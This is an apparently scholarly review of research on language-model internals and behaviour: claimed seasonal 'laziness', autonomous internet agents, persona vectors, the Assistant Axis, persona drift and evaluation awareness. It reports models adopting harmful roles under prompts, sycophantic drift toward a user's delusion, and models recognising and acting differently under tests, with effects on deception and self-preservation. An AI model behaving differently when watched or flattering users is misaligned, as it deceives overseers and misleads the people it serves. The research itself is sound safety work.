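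Zahran and colleagues have done a small version of the first control. They kept the date and the rest of the set-up fixed, and their reruns reproduced every answer character for character. In one test, they repeated 786 adversarial prompts that had previously made a model give harmful answers, and got the same 786 responses. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers weren't looking for rhythms. Still, a system that gives the same output whenever its input and set-up are the same has no obvious source of rhythm.

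### December and hormones

The best-known claim about a seasonal rhythm in a language model dates from December 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. A developer, Rob Lynch, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with system prompts that set the date in either May or December. In the results Willison quotes, there were 477 answers for each month, and they averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5% that would very rarely arise by chance.

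Attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had reproduced it. The researcher Ian Arawjo could not. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he objected that Lynch had used the wrong statistical test, because the lengths did not follow a bell curve. This objection is weak because Lynch had 477 answers per month, and averages of that many values come close to a bell curve anyway. Arawjo's failure to reproduce the result is a better reason to doubt the effect. Science Times (2023) quotes an update in which he still couldn't reproduce it with a sample of 240. If that means 240 answers per month, he had about a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's.

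Later work gives the idea little support. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no consistent trend in accuracy over the year, and a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They tested newer models and measured accuracy rather than answer length, so they haven't strictly refuted Lynch. But even if he was right, GPT-4 Turbo had no internal calendar. Its answers would have become shorter because December appeared in the prompt, and the same prompt would have had the same effect in July.

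Levinson and Agostino, who wrote simulated hormone cycles into system prompts, mention holiday laziness as an established fact. Their prompts for the menstrual phase contained more sad words, and those for ovulation more happy ones. On four standard benchmarks, models scored slightly higher with "morning" prompts than with "night" prompts, but none of the trends was statistically significant, so even a deliberate daily cycle in the prompt had no clear effect on how well the models answered.

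### Agents that seem to act unprompted

Scores on a fixed question are weak evidence of whether a system ever starts something by itself. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by running six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had memories, online accounts and a budget, but no assigned task. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another sold a book of its essays for $5.

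The researchers sorted about 10,500 of the agents' messages on Discord, a chat platform. They counted a message as a reaction if someone else had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first nearly all the messages were reactions, but later most were spontaneous.

The rule is simple and easy to repeat, but it measures how recently someone posted, not what caused the message. A reply that comes after 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, and an unrelated remark that happens to follow another message counts as a reaction. The result therefore depends on how busy the channel is. If an agent posts at times that have nothing to do with anyone else, and others post at random at an average rate of λ messages an hour, then

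spontaneous share = exp(−λ/4),

because 15 minutes is a quarter of an hour. With four messages an hour from others, 37% of the agent's messages would count as spontaneous. With one an hour, 78% would, although the agent has not changed. This matters because the total number of messages fell after 9 May, when the researchers put the agents on a fixed allowance of $15 a day, while the spontaneous share stayed high.

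The rule also takes only Discord messages into account. One agent, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. If sami mentioned the game on Discord during a quiet hour, the rule would label the message spontaneous.

An agent that receives no messages from anyone still receives many other cues. A scheduled signal, called the heartbeat, wakes it at regular intervals, though agents could later change the interval. When it wakes, it reads files it wrote earlier about its identity and policies. Background programs also send it suggestions for things to do and questions about itself. A regular pattern in its messages might therefore reflect only the heartbeat.

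The largest cue was probably the system prompt. The original prompt described the agent as a personal assistant, included the line "You have no independent goals", and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself. They could test the prompt's effect by restoring the old version for a week and then switching back, with the heartbeat and traffic unchanged.

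They also report that the agents became easier to tell apart by their undirected writing between early April and mid-May. The agents ran on different models, which might explain some of the difference, but each also had its own accumulating memory. Two of the six, sami and uro, used the same version of Claude, and another two used the same version of Gemini. If the members of each pair wrote as differently from each other as from the rest, their histories would explain the differences better than their weights. Giving two agents identical memories and different models would test the effect of the weights directly.

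## Evidence from inside the model

Giving two agents identical memories but different models changes every weight at once. With an open model, a researcher can make a much smaller change by pausing the computation partway through, altering one internal signal, and letting the model continue with the same prompt. If the behaviour changes, the prompt can't be the reason. Free runs don't provide this kind of evidence. However, a change in behaviour doesn't show that the same signal produces the model's ordinary behaviour.

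### How to find, read and change a direction

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call these numbers activations and treat the list at a given layer as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point forward or backward along one direction might make the text ruder or more polite.

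The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for rude answers and (1, 2) for polite ones. The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1, so only the first number matters. To read a new activation h, the researcher computes its projection h·v. For h = (3, 7) this is 3, halfway between the rude average and the polite one. To change the activation, the researcher adds a multiple of v while the model is writing:

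h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Researchers call this steering. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it.

A signal that is easy to read from a model's activations may not affect its behaviour. Asvin G. and Lindsey could read how uncertain a model was about its next token, but steering that signal barely changed the uncertainty. Steering a different signal, which tracked how surprising the latest token had been, did change it.

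A causal test therefore has to intervene in the model, for example by adding v. Adding any large enough vector disturbs the output, so the researcher also has to check that a random vector of the same size doesn't have the same effect. The prompts should be new, and the text should stay coherent. Even then, adding v shows only that v can produce the behaviour. To find out whether v causes the behaviour when nothing has been added, the researcher has to remove v where the behaviour normally occurs and see whether the behaviour stops.

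### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). To find a vector, they use one system prompt to bring out the trait in a chat model and another to suppress it, then take the difference between the average activations under the two prompts.

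In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to versions of OLMo-3 7B saved during training. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a malicious character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet. For each of four traits they used 20 questions with five versions of the description. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that passed on both counted towards the averages.

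In one test on the base model, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5, so the effect varied widely between answers. The figures would be about the same if one answer in seven rose to around 75 and the others didn't change.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors pointed in a different direction from the final ones (their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but they could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training weakened the effect, mainly at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Results were similar on a second model, Apertus 8B, except that early vectors for evil hardly worked on its assistant version.

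The directions therefore come from pretraining, but they don't show how strongly a model tends towards a trait by default. A model with an unsteered evil score of 1.5, for example, hardly has a disposition to be evil. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the default tendencies of two open models followed their training. For 16 of 17 clinician traits, the trait came naturally to the models if experts considered it desirable and didn't if they considered it undesirable.

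### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's usual character from the others it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was among the most advanced models. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each one. It also answered the same questions in its usual character, with a neutral system prompt or none.

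The axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. The roles varied most along a line from bards, ghosts and leviathans to reviewers and consultants, and the axis pointed in much the same direction as this line. The order of the roles along the line was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Their prose is reminiscent of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself, but the study did not include Claude.

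Steering the other way, towards the Assistant, made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful role. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a role. When steering prevented a harmful answer, the model usually redirected the request to something harmless instead of refusing it.

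The team also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping:

h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here τ is the lowest position allowed on the axis. If τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is already 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new tests.

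Capping is closer to the removal test than ordinary steering is. The harmful prompt stays the same, but the model can't move away from the Assistant end of the axis, and many of the harmful answers disappear. Movement along the axis must therefore be part of how such prompts work, though about 40% of the harmful answers remain. A reading on the axis can also help show whether an odd prompt has brought out a different character or made the usual one behave differently, which outputs alone don't settle.

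### Drift in long conversations

Models also moved along the axis when nobody asked them to play a role. Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held with each of the three models that played the user.

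In one conversation, a user became convinced they were discovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured answers. This was one of a few chosen cases, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

A model's position after the first turn correlated at 0.39–0.52 with its rate of harmful answers in the second turn, or 15–27% of the variance. Being far from the Assistant end isn't harmful in itself. Models playing angels were about as far from it as models playing demons, but they gave fewer harmful answers.

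The evidence suggests that the drift comes more from the user than from the model moving at its own pace, as it would in a free run. The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues infer that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message.

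Their analysis can't fully separate the effect of the message from that of the history, because a simulated user reacts to what the model has just written. A better test would send the same message at the end of a coding conversation and a therapy conversation. The history mattered when Beckmann and Butlin edited Qwen's cache, which is a reason to expect it to matter here too.

The same difficulty affects the study's example of recovery. A prompt turned Qwen into an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped. After the user asked enough practical questions, the position returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half the reruns. The researchers take this as a sign of an Assistant attractor. But the practical questions were pushing the model back, so we can't tell whether it would have returned without them.

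### When the prompt looks like a test

Emptying the prompt may accidentally add a cue. Real users rarely send a model only the words "This study analyzes", so a model might treat such a prompt as a sign of a test. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Researchers have mostly measured it with benchmark questions, so it is unclear how strongly a nearly empty prompt suggests a test.

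Odd wording does seem to matter. *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a blog post about Anthropic research, describes a method that translates a model's activations into words. Researchers using it found signs of unspoken test recognition in under 1% of real conversations and in 16–26% of test transcripts. The signal fell when they rewrote test prompts to resemble real users' messages. The post describes these as safety tests, but Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* attributes the 26% to a coding benchmark.

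Open models are only moderately good at recognising tests when asked. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

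A model's activations can contain more information than its answers. When the researchers reworded another set of questions, one model's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a classifier reading its activations still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. Every model's activations distinguished tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but no model showed any sign of recognition in more than 6.1% of its answers. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would show recognition.

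Recognising a test matters for safety mainly if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. This fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only because they recognised a test, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance.

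Altering the internal signal is a more direct test, because the wording stays fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Nayan and colleagues found that pushing the activations towards "test" raised compliance with harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "ordinary use" lowered it by a similar amount. Random vectors had no such effect. So the signal affects this model's behaviour, though the usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test.

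Results for Claude Mythos Preview fit that worry better, but only partly. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of Anthropic's system card, reports that suppressing signals related to test recognition made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Across six steering conditions, however, more test awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour, so reducing awareness doesn't simply reveal worse underlying dispositions.

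In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

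### Steering and clock transplants

Steering resembles the transplants of clock tissue between hamsters more closely than an empty prompt does, because it changes something inside the model and leaves the input alone. But the graft brought its own rhythm, whereas a researcher chooses the direction and strength of a steering vector. In that respect steering is more like an injection of adrenaline, which makes a calm person's heart race without showing that the person was anxious.

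Researchers can put the same questions to versions of a model saved at different stages of training, whose weights differ. In Heidari and colleagues' study, 0.9% of answers by the base version of Olmo 3 32B contained some sign that the model recognised a test, compared with 6.1% for the final version. Training probably caused part of this increase, but the final version also wrote out its reasoning before answering, which gave it more opportunity to mention a test.

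A true equivalent of the hamster experiment would swap one part of the weights between two versions of a model with different habits. If each habit moved with the swapped part when both versions were given the same prompts, that part would be a good candidate for the habit's source.

### Objections to the internal evidence

A direction may reflect the examples researchers used to find it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat. She then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. The classifier labelled 94.5% of them as benchmark questions, so it had mostly learned to recognise the format.

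After Devbunova trained the classifier on both formats for both kinds of prompt, its error fell to 7.2%. This is a large improvement, but the classifier may still not have learned what a test is. Each combination of format and kind came from its own collection, and Devbunova used the same four collections to train and evaluate the classifier. It could therefore have learned to recognise features of the collections, such as the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Evaluating it on prompts from entirely new collections would help to settle this.

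A search can also miss a direction that exists. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the standard method failed to find a direction in one model, but the researchers recovered it by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version. Failing to find a direction for deception, for example, is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

Steering can also push a model into states that no prompt would produce. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 32B returned nothing at some steering strengths. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods on three smaller models. Ordinary steering with a difference of averages reached trait scores of 46–75 when the answers had a coherence score of 80, but only 29–35 when the answers had to be as coherent as those produced by prompting. Much of the apparent effect of steering along a direction may therefore depend on accepting less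 coherent text. This objection applies less to capping, which changes activations only when they leave the normal range.

Finally, an internal signal can itself be a response to the prompt. If v is the direction and h(c, w) is the activation produced by context c and weights w, the reading is

s(c, w) = v·h(c, w).

Results from inside the model still depend on context, just as results from its output do. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that prompts shift the same internal traits that steering does. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. An experimenter therefore has to repeat both the internal measurements and the interventions across many contexts.

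To find out why the hypothetical Model A skips its final check, a researcher would have to give it a task with a deadline, look for the signal the deadline produces, and remove that signal to see whether Model A then does the check.
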